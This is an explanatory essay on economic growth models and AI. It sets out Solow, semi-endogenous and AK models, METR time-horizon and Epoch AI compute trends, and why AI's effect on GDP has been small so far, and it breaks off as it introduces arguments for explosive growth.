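# Whether AI capabilities would grow faster than economic output, and what growth models say about it

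## What do growth models say about why economies grow at a steady rate?

Economic growth is the rise over time in output, the inflation-adjusted market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Official statistics measure output as gross domestic product (GDP). In the United States, GDP per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to explain this steady growth in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown much faster, multiplying by about 4.5 every year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

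That gap could last, or it could close because AI speeds up the economy or AI progress slows down. The history of computing shows why it is risky to infer one growth rate from the other. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Economists study the connection with growth models, which are small sets of equations that describe how workers, machines and ideas produce output, and how that output pays for machines and research.

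### Steady growth as a fact to explain

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Each year's gain is larger than the last because the same percentage applies to a larger total. Dividing 70 by a small percentage rate gives the doubling time in years, so output per person that grows by 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years. Over 150 years it rises almost twentyfold, while at 3 percent it would rise about 84-fold, which is why economists care about a single percentage point. A quantity that multiplies by 4.5 each year doubles every five and a half months.

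In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts" about industrial economies. Jones and Romer (2010) recount in *The New Kaldor Facts* that he meant them to guide the people then building growth models. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, single out two of them as cornerstones of the theory. The first is that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and the second is that the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, stays roughly constant at around two thirds. Both facts describe the industrial era, and world growth was slower before it.

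### Why machines alone cannot keep growth going

A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. The usual textbook form is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour, and A is the productivity with which the economy uses them. The exponent α equals capital's share of output, about one third. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling workers and machines together doubles output. Doubling only the machines multiplies it by 2^(1/3), or 1.26.

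The Solow model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published separately in 1956, adds a rule for how machines accumulate. People save a fixed fraction of output and turn it into new machines, while a fixed fraction of existing machines wears out. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, A equals 1, a machine costs one unit of output, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year.

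| Machines | Output | New machines in the year | Machines that wear out | Growth of the machine stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15% |
| 200 | 126 | 25 | 10 | 7.6% |
| 400 | 159 | 32 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 800 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, but output rises more slowly because the same 100 workers have to run all of them. At 800 machines, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Saving more only delays this. If people saved 40 percent instead, growth would stop at about 2,260 machines and an output of 283.

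Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from A. Economists call A total factor productivity (TFP) and measure its growth as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. A rise in TFP increases output directly, and the higher output pays for more machines, which increase output further. With a constant workforce, output grows at the rate of TFP growth, g, plus α times the growth rate of machines. In steady growth, machines and output grow at the same rate, so that rate must be g/(1−α), which is the formula in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If α is one third, 1 percent TFP growth produces 1.5 percent output growth.

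### How well machines can stand in for workers

The gains from extra machines shrink more slowly when machines can do workers' jobs. A taxi firm with ten cars and ten drivers earns nothing extra from an eleventh car unless it also hires an eleventh driver. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of cars to drivers when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For the taxi firm, σ is close to zero. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

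The production function above has σ equal to exactly 1. A more general version allows any value:

Y = [α K^ρ + (1−α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If an economy starts with one unit each of machines and labour, and α is one third, the effect of multiplying the machines by 100 depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, output rises by 49 percent, and no number of machines could raise it by more than 50 percent. If σ is 1, output rises 4.6-fold. If σ is 2, it rises 16-fold, and as more machines are added, output comes closer to growing in proportion to them, so the economy can keep growing by accumulating machines alone.

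The evidence that Trammell and Korinek cite puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no higher than 1. They explain what this implies for the two Kaldor facts. Since output can be used to make more machines but not more people, labour is the scarcer input, and inventors profit most from technology that increases the effective labour each worker supplies. In rich countries such technology has advanced by about 2 percent a year. Machines and effective labour then both grow at the same rate as output, and the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant.

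Two centuries of automation make steady growth harder to explain. In the simplest model of automation, α rises with the fraction of tasks that machines perform, so both the growth rate g/(1−α) and capital's share of income should have risen. Neither did in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this by treating tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Automated goods become cheap and people spend a falling share of income on them, as happened with food after farming mechanised, while the tasks that still need people become the "weak links" that limit output. In their worked example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth stays steady and capital's share levels off near one third, even though the fraction of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero. This result depends on automation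 proceeding at the right pace, and they concede that nobody yet knows enough about how automation advances to say why it should. Another explanation, which they take from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones.

### Where productivity comes from

The Solow model does not explain why A grows. In later models, A grows because of research. These models build on Paul Romer's point that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

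In the first models of this kind, a constant number of researchers produced constant growth, and doubling their number doubled the growth rate for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified equation for the production of ideas. In the notation of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads

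dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is its increase per year. L is now the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while at λ = 0.5 it raises progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances. A fixed team of researchers raises A by the same percentage every year at β = 0, by the same absolute amount at β = 1, and by a shrinking absolute amount when β is above 1.

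Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is positive, the denominator rises with every advance. Growth can hold steady only if L^λ rises at the same rate as A^β, so technology must grow at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3, keeping technology growing by 1 percent a year takes 3 percent more researchers every year. If their number stopped rising, the growth rate would fall to one eighth of its starting value by the time technology doubled. Since the share of people working in research cannot exceed 100 percent, the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population in the long run. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but population, which the model takes from outside, sets its long-run rate.

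The main evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with its results in the US economy as a whole and in particular industries, products and firms. Since the 1930s the effective number of American researchers has grown many times over, while TFP growth has stayed level or declined. For the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, the paper's estimate of β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75, as reported in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The estimate depends on the assumed λ because the data mostly reveal the ratio of λ to β.

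Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over some twenty doublings, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by only about 15 percent. β for chips is therefore only about 0.2, the lowest value they found, compared with around 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. A technology can thus get steadily harder to improve and still improve quickly, if β is small and research effort keeps rising.

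These estimates are rough. Jones suspects that official counts miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm, and it is unclear how many foreign researchers to include in a calculation about American productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the interpretation and suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, the economy-wide β overstates how hard discovery itself has become. This objection is weaker for Moore's law, where the measure of progress is a physical count of transistors. Some theorists kept β at zero within each product line and assumed that the number of lines grows with the number of researchers, so that research per line never rises. The product-level data are evidence against that version, because effort rises and progress per researcher falls within individual products too.

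The theory also gives reason to doubt that the steady 2 percent growth of the past 150 years will last. In a back-of-the-envelope accounting for the United States since the 1950s, Jones attributes 0.5 points of the 2 percent to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to a better allocation of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, and 0.7 to a growing share of people in research. Population growth accounts for the remaining 0.3 points, and it is the only one of these sources that can continue indefinitely. American educational attainment has already levelled off. The model does not require these contributions to add up to a constant rate, and Jones concludes that growth could slow markedly. How soon depends on β. If ideas were growing at 2 percent a year and their long-run rate were 1 percent, their growth would take 14 years to fall to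 1.5 percent with β at 3, and 203 years with β at 0.2.

### When growth slows, holds steady or accelerates

Much of the later argument about AI comes down to one exponent. Ord writes the general case as

dA/dt = k A^r

where k is a constant. The exponent r is an elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. Here it is the percentage by which yearly progress rises when the level of technology is 1 percent higher. The growth rate is k A^(r−1), so it falls as A rises if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and climbs if r is above 1. The table starts each case at a growth rate of 2 percent a year.

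| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 117 years | 933 years | 7,467 years |
| 0 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years |

When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and it occurs whenever r is even slightly above 1. Ord knows of nobody in the field who expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation would stop describing the world before then, though it might describe a very large rise first. Growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite at a finite date. This happens if dA/dt equals A log A, which no fixed power of A can reproduce.

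In the ideas production function with a constant number of researchers, r is 1 − β. For the US economy, r is about −2 (the top row of the table). Bloom and colleagues found a positive β nearly everywhere they looked, so r is below 1 even for computer chips. Only a growing research workforce has kept technology from slowing down in this way. The Solow economy stalled for a similar reason, when it had 800 machines but only 100 workers. A richer country can buy more machines and build more laboratories, but it cannot buy more people, so labour limits both production and research. AI that could do the work of a driver or a researcher would run on chips, and a richer country can buy more of those.

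## How fast are AI capabilities and economic output growing now?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the American economy grows by a little over 2 percent. Developers also get more out of each chip, and the systems they build can do more kinds of work each year. What these systems can do is the hardest part of AI's growth to measure, and the best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

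### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR measures an AI agent's ability as a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it has assembled more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times paid, skilled professionals on most of them, and AI agents attempt the same tasks. The agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50 percent success rate. Task length means the time a person needs, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

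The 50 percent success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Data back to 2019 showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year, and METR (2026) confirmed this trend with a larger set of tasks. Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, which METR needed because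 its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor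 of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference using data on AI's performance inside Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI data came from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons Naam projected from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not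 measure these projected horizons directly, so some of the gap may come from the projection method. Critics also suggested to Naam that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

A 33-fold gap would matter little for growth if it stayed the same size. It is about five doublings, so at the current pace AI would reach any given task length in real work about 18 months later than projected. More seriously, Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern holds, tenfold a year overstates how fast AI is improving at ordinary work.

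### Chips, algorithms and revenue

Sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles statistics on AI. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the data are too noisy to tell, and Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation of chips. The total stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and about 3.3-fold a year over the whole period since 2022. When sales grow this fast, recent purchases make up most of the stock, so the stock soon grows at about the same rate as sales.

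Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated total AI chip sales to date at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This has been possible because leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast the world makes chips. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a faster buildout would require dramatic changes in the economy.

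Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites another estimate of threefold a year. The GPT-2 figure excludes gains from later teaching models to reason or use tools, so a fuller count would be higher. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply each other. If a developer trains with five times as much compute each year and the algorithms become three times as efficient, the result is the same as using fifteen times as much compute with unchanged algorithms.

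The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and competition between sellers all contribute, so the fall in price is a poor measure of any one of them.

Recent revenue figures for AI companies are harder to find than figures for chips. Epoch AI calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue rose more than ninefold in 2023–2024, which is about threefold a year if the growth took two years. By mid-2026, the firms that produce AI models were a noticeable part of the American software industry, according to Carollo and colleagues.

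The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, is broader than METR's time horizon. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic, a leading developer, was advancing. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had gained points on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to threefold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

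| What is growing | Source and date | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon, latest trend | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 10 |
| AI time horizon, 2019–2025 | METR, January 2026 | about 3.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | METR, November 2026 | none (pace at Anthropic about doubled) |
| Compute used to train leading language models | Epoch AI, 2026 | about 5 |
| Computing power of all AI chips | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 2.6 |
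| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Epoch AI, October 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Cunningham and colleagues and Carollo and colleagues, 2026 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2023–2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 | about 3 |
| US output per person | Jones, 2021 (150-year average) | 1.02 |
| World output | national accounts (average of recent decades) | about 1.03 |

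### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The index has no yearly multiple because its points cannot be converted into percentages. The time horizon has a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score may reflect a huge advance or a trivial one.

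METR's own method shows how much depends on the choice of unit. It assumes that an agent with time horizon h succeeds on a task that takes a person t hours with probability

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same agent could instead get a score on an index that adds ten points for every tenfold rise in h. Someone who rewrote the formula in index points would predict exactly the same success rate on every task, so no test result could ever favour one unit over the other. The next table follows an imaginary series of agents whose horizon grows tenfold a year, with s set to 1.

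| Year | Time horizon | Index | Success rate on ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 10 hours | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 hours | 30 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 hours | 40 | 99% |

The table shows three measures of the same agents. The horizon grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, and the success rate climbs quickly in the middle years before levelling off. Epoch builds the ECI in much the same way as this index. A statistical model gives each AI a score and each test a difficulty, and predicts results from the difference between them. Adding 100 to every score and difficulty would not change the predictions, so a 5 percent rise in the ECI is not meaningful.

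An hour of human work does not represent a constant amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the growth before 2025 easier to achieve, but not the growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past that range by then.

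In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers have focused much of their recent training on such problems. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### From capability to output

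Output does have a common unit, since statisticians add up different goods and services according to what people pay for them. That makes it possible to measure capability by the output it produces. AI's contribution to output growth is

growth from AI = ε × growth of capability

where ε is the elasticity of output to capability. Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity in this way to connect AI capabilities to the rest of the economy. When capability multiplies by m in a year, output multiplies by m^ε.

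If ε were 0.002 (an invented number) with the time horizon as the measure of capability, a tenfold rise in the horizon would multiply output by 10^0.002, a gain of 0.46 percent. An economy that would have grown by 2 percent would then grow by about 2.5 percent. If the square root of the horizon were the measure instead, capability would grow only 3.2-fold a year, but the elasticity would have to be 0.004 to describe the same economy, and the gain would again be 0.46 percent. Because the choice of unit doesn't change the result, the formula allows a comparison that the raw growth rates do not.

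The same arithmetic shows how capability could outpace output for a very long time. If the elasticity ε stayed at 0.002 and capability grew tenfold each year, then after three years AI would be a thousand times more capable and the economy 1.4 percent larger. Each later year would add another 0.46 percent. Economic growth can keep accelerating only if capability grows at a rising rate or the elasticity rises. The elasticity might rise as AI takes over more kinds of work, or fall if the work that AI cannot do comes to limit everything else.

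The elasticity also depends on which capabilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the tests that AI researchers use, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. If recent gains are mostly narrow, a tenfold rise in the time horizon may add very little to output. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which suggests that progress is fairly general, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

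### What AI has added to the American economy so far

Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT launched. Investment in data centres had climbed sharply, and consumers and firms were adopting AI quickly, though most firms still used it lightly or not at all. There was some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but the effect on productivity across the economy looked small. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the rise to causes that predate generative AI.

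These findings concern two ways AI can raise GDP. Building a data centre raises it immediately, because the national accounts count the construction and equipment as investment even if the building is never useful. Using AI raises GDP only when people or firms produce more with it. In the American figures for 2026, the effect of building data centres appears to be large, while the effect of using AI appears to be roughly zero.

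GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Imports matter a great deal for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Suppose American companies spend an extra $100 billion on data centres in a year, including $60 billion on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion, so American GDP rises by only $40 billion, or 0.13 percent of an economy of about $30 trillion. The other $60 billion adds to output in the countries that made the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so that is where the amount spent on AI most overstates the effect on GDP.

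Spending on data centres also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If it reached $1 trillion and stayed there, it would hold GDP at a higher level but add nothing to the next year's growth. Some of the money has also gone into higher prices. Carollo and colleagues report price rises for memory chips and other data centre inputs, which, together with higher software prices, were large enough to push up overall inflation. Economists measure growth after removing inflation, so a dollar of investment at higher prices adds less to measured growth.

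Commentators often overstate how much the AI boom adds to GDP because they ignore imports. Messer (2026), the founder of an AI company, argues in the opinion piece *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that growth would look even flatter without the more than $300 billion that the largest cloud companies spent in 2025 on data centres, chips and power. He is right that growth would be lower, but subtracting the whole sum from GDP would remove the imported chips twice, because GDP already excludes imports.

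The effect of using AI should appear in productivity, which usually means output per hour worked. Output per hour can also rise just because each worker has more machines, so TFP growth, which removes the contribution of capital, is a better test of whether firms have improved how they work. A small effect would not show up quickly in either measure, because American productivity growth often swings by a full percentage point from one year to the next. Swings of that size would hide a contribution as large as the 0.46 points in the illustration. The lack of a clear effect by mid-2026 is good evidence against a large boost so far, but weak evidence against a modest one.

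It is even weaker evidence about the future. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Messer recounts that productivity growth picked up only after another decade of investment in computers. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects because they regard it as a general purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving, and leads people to invent other things. The gains from such technologies can continue for many years.

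### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts most services at the price people pay, so it misses much of the value of free ones. Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a blood test may gain a great deal without changing output. If the chatbot replaces a paid appointment with a tax adviser, output falls, even though the customer gets the same advice for free. Messer believes that millions of people now consult AI who never had a doctor, lawyer or tutor to ask. Almost none of that benefit would appear in GDP beyond subscription and advertising revenue.

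GDP also excludes work that people do for themselves, such as cooking, home repairs and looking after their own children, so it leaves out any help that AI gives with these tasks. It can miss gains in paid work too. An employee who finishes a report in two hours instead of six, then works less hard for the rest of the day, produces the same output in the same recorded hours.

Other gains disappear when statisticians adjust for inflation. If a software company adds AI features and raises its price by 20 percent, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase reflects a better product and how much is inflation. Carollo and colleagues suspect that new AI features explain part of the recent rise in software prices. To the extent that the official price index treats such improvements as inflation, output statistics understate growth.

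Firms also invest in ways that the accounts do not record. A company that adopts AI may spend a year retraining its staff and reorganising its work. The wages count as a cost, but the know-how it gains does not count as output, so productivity appears to fall. When the company later benefits from that know-how, its productivity appears to rise faster than it really does. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. If AI is now in the dip, it is already having some effect that will only appear in later productivity figures.

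None of these omissions is new. GDP also missed most of the value of broadcast television and web search, so the omissions can hide an acceleration only if the missing value is growing faster than before. For American growth to be one percentage point higher than the official figure, the uncounted benefits would have to rise by about $300 billion in a single year, or roughly $900 per person, and by at least as much again each year after that.

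## What happens to growth when machines can replace labour and build more machines?

The small effect of AI on output so far comes from systems that help people with their work. In growth models, machines that could do all of the work would have a very different effect. The Solow economy stalled because it could build more machines but not more workers to run them. It would no longer stall if it could also build machines to replace those workers.

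### When output rises in proportion to machines

If machines can do every job, including building more machines, then doubling the machines doubles every input to production, and output doubles too. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = aK

where a is the yearly output from each unit of capital. Economists call this an AK model, after the usual letters. Machines accumulate as in the Solow model. If s is the fraction of output that people save and w is the fraction of machines that wears out each year, the stock of machines changes by

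dK/dt = sY − wK = (sa − w)K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital. Output grows at the same rate because it is proportional to capital:

growth rate = sa − w

The formula no longer includes the number of machines, so a stays constant as they accumulate, and growth continues even if nobody invents anything. In the Solow economy, a fell as machines accumulated, until sa was no larger than w and growth stopped.

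The economy's growth rate depends on what the machines cost relative to what they produce. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, people can use capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots that do workers' jobs. The table applies that model to the stalled economy, with saving still at 20 percent and wear at 5 percent. It gives robot prices relative to a worker's earnings before the robots arrived.

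| Output per unit of capital (a) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Price of a robot that replaces one worker | Wage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.7% | 42 years | 18 months' wages | 50% of before |
| 1 | 15% | 5 years | 3.5 months' wages | 29% of before |
| 2 | 35% | 2.3 years | 5 weeks' wages | 20% of before |

So replacing labour is not enough to make growth fast. Robots that cost 18 months' wages would be a bargain for employers, but an economy built on them would grow no faster than rich countries do today. Growth also depends on how long the machines last. If 20 percent of them wore out each year, as might happen with chips, only the economy in the last row would grow, and its annual growth rate would be 15 percentage points lower than in the table.

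Real robots might be cheap enough for their numbers to grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the price of the best humanoid robots at about $100,000. A robot that could do a person's job almost around the clock would work five times as many hours as an employee, and its work could cover the price of a second robot in about six months. That calculation leaves out the factories, steel and electricity that a growing number of robots would need.

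This can happen eventually even if robots never become cheaper. As an economy accumulates equipment, its workers become more productive and their wages rise, until a robot with a fixed price is worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely eventually, whether or not current data show signs of it.

If technology keeps raising *a*, the productivity of capital, growth accelerates, as if robots doubled in number in the first year and tripled in the second. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which production generates data that makes capital more productive. If *a* rises with output in this way, growth is hyperbolic.

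Machines could also drive growth if they replaced workers only in the factories that make machines. Consumer goods would still need people. If the stock of machines grew by 35 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in making those goods were exactly 1, consumption would grow by about 12 percent a year and labour would keep its two-thirds share of income from those goods. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case. With an elasticity below 1, consumption would grow only as fast as technology made the remaining workers more productive.

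### Growth from falling computer prices

The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version of this argument with numbers. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a standard production function:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

In this model, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and L is labour, which includes both people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. Computers first complement workers and later substitute for them. While computers are expensive, nobody uses them as workers, and wages rise along with output per person. Computer prices keep falling until a machine worker costs less than a person. From then on, investors build as many machine workers as they can profitably employ.

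The growth rate changes at that point. If g is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth and c is the rate at which computer prices fall, then

before: growth = (g + αn + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

after: growth = (g + (α + γ)c) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. With these values, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before the change, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months.

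Almost all of this increase comes from falling computer prices. Before machines take over, these prices affect only the 2 percent of the economy that consists of computers, but afterwards they also determine the cost of labour. The formula would give growth of 37 percent with computer prices halving every 2.5 years, but only 4.3 percent, the same as before, if prices stopped falling once machines had taken over.

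Hanson deliberately chose cautious assumptions. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent, whereas in the AK model it would double. If people kept jobs worth 5 percent of output, for example because customers wanted a human waiter, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18. He was less cautious in assuming that people could build any machine instantly and that none would wear out.

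Wages in his model fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, unless people keep some jobs to themselves. Incomes could still rise quickly for anyone who owns a share of the machines.

### When output follows compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats compute as the input that replaces labour. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work that computers do by controlling machinery. He then separates the work that an economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy, from work it could manage without, such as live entertainment. As compute becomes abundant, it takes over all of the essential work. In the simplest case, output becomes

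Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's stock of compute and H is the compute it would take to do everything that people can do. H is fixed while Q keeps growing, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. It would grow faster still if compute also did scientific research.

The computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, but output would not necessarily grow that fast after AGI. Restrepo assumes that compute grows and does not explain how. Compute can grow this fast today because chips are a small part of the world economy, so buyers can increase spending on them much faster than output rises. Once compute produced most of the world's output, spending on it could not keep outpacing output. The growth of compute would then depend on the share of output that people invested and on how much compute each dollar bought, much as in the AK model.

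His prediction also concerns the very long run, which could be far off if physical work needs much more compute than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example with one cognitive task and one physical task. Machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after 92 years, and in between labour keeps about half of all income. These dates depend on numbers chosen for illustration, but the example shows how one hard category of work could keep people essential for decades.

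All of these models imply that labour's share of income falls towards zero if machines can fully replace workers across the economy, but they disagree about wages. In Restrepo's model, nobody earns more than the cost of the compute that would do the same work, yet workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He reasons that together they could always go on producing without AI, as they did before.

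Wages fall by half or more in the table above, which seems to contradict Restrepo, but his workers start out with no machines. Trammell and Korinek's workers already rely on equipment, and their wages fall when owners of capital invest in robots instead of that equipment. Trammell and Korinek also show that wages could rise quickly if machines were good but imperfect substitutes for people. Restrepo acknowledges that his result can fail when production also needs something else that is scarce, such as land.

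### Three arguments for growth of 30 percent a year

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI that can replace most human labour would bring explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by 30 percent or more a year. They give three reasons why it might.

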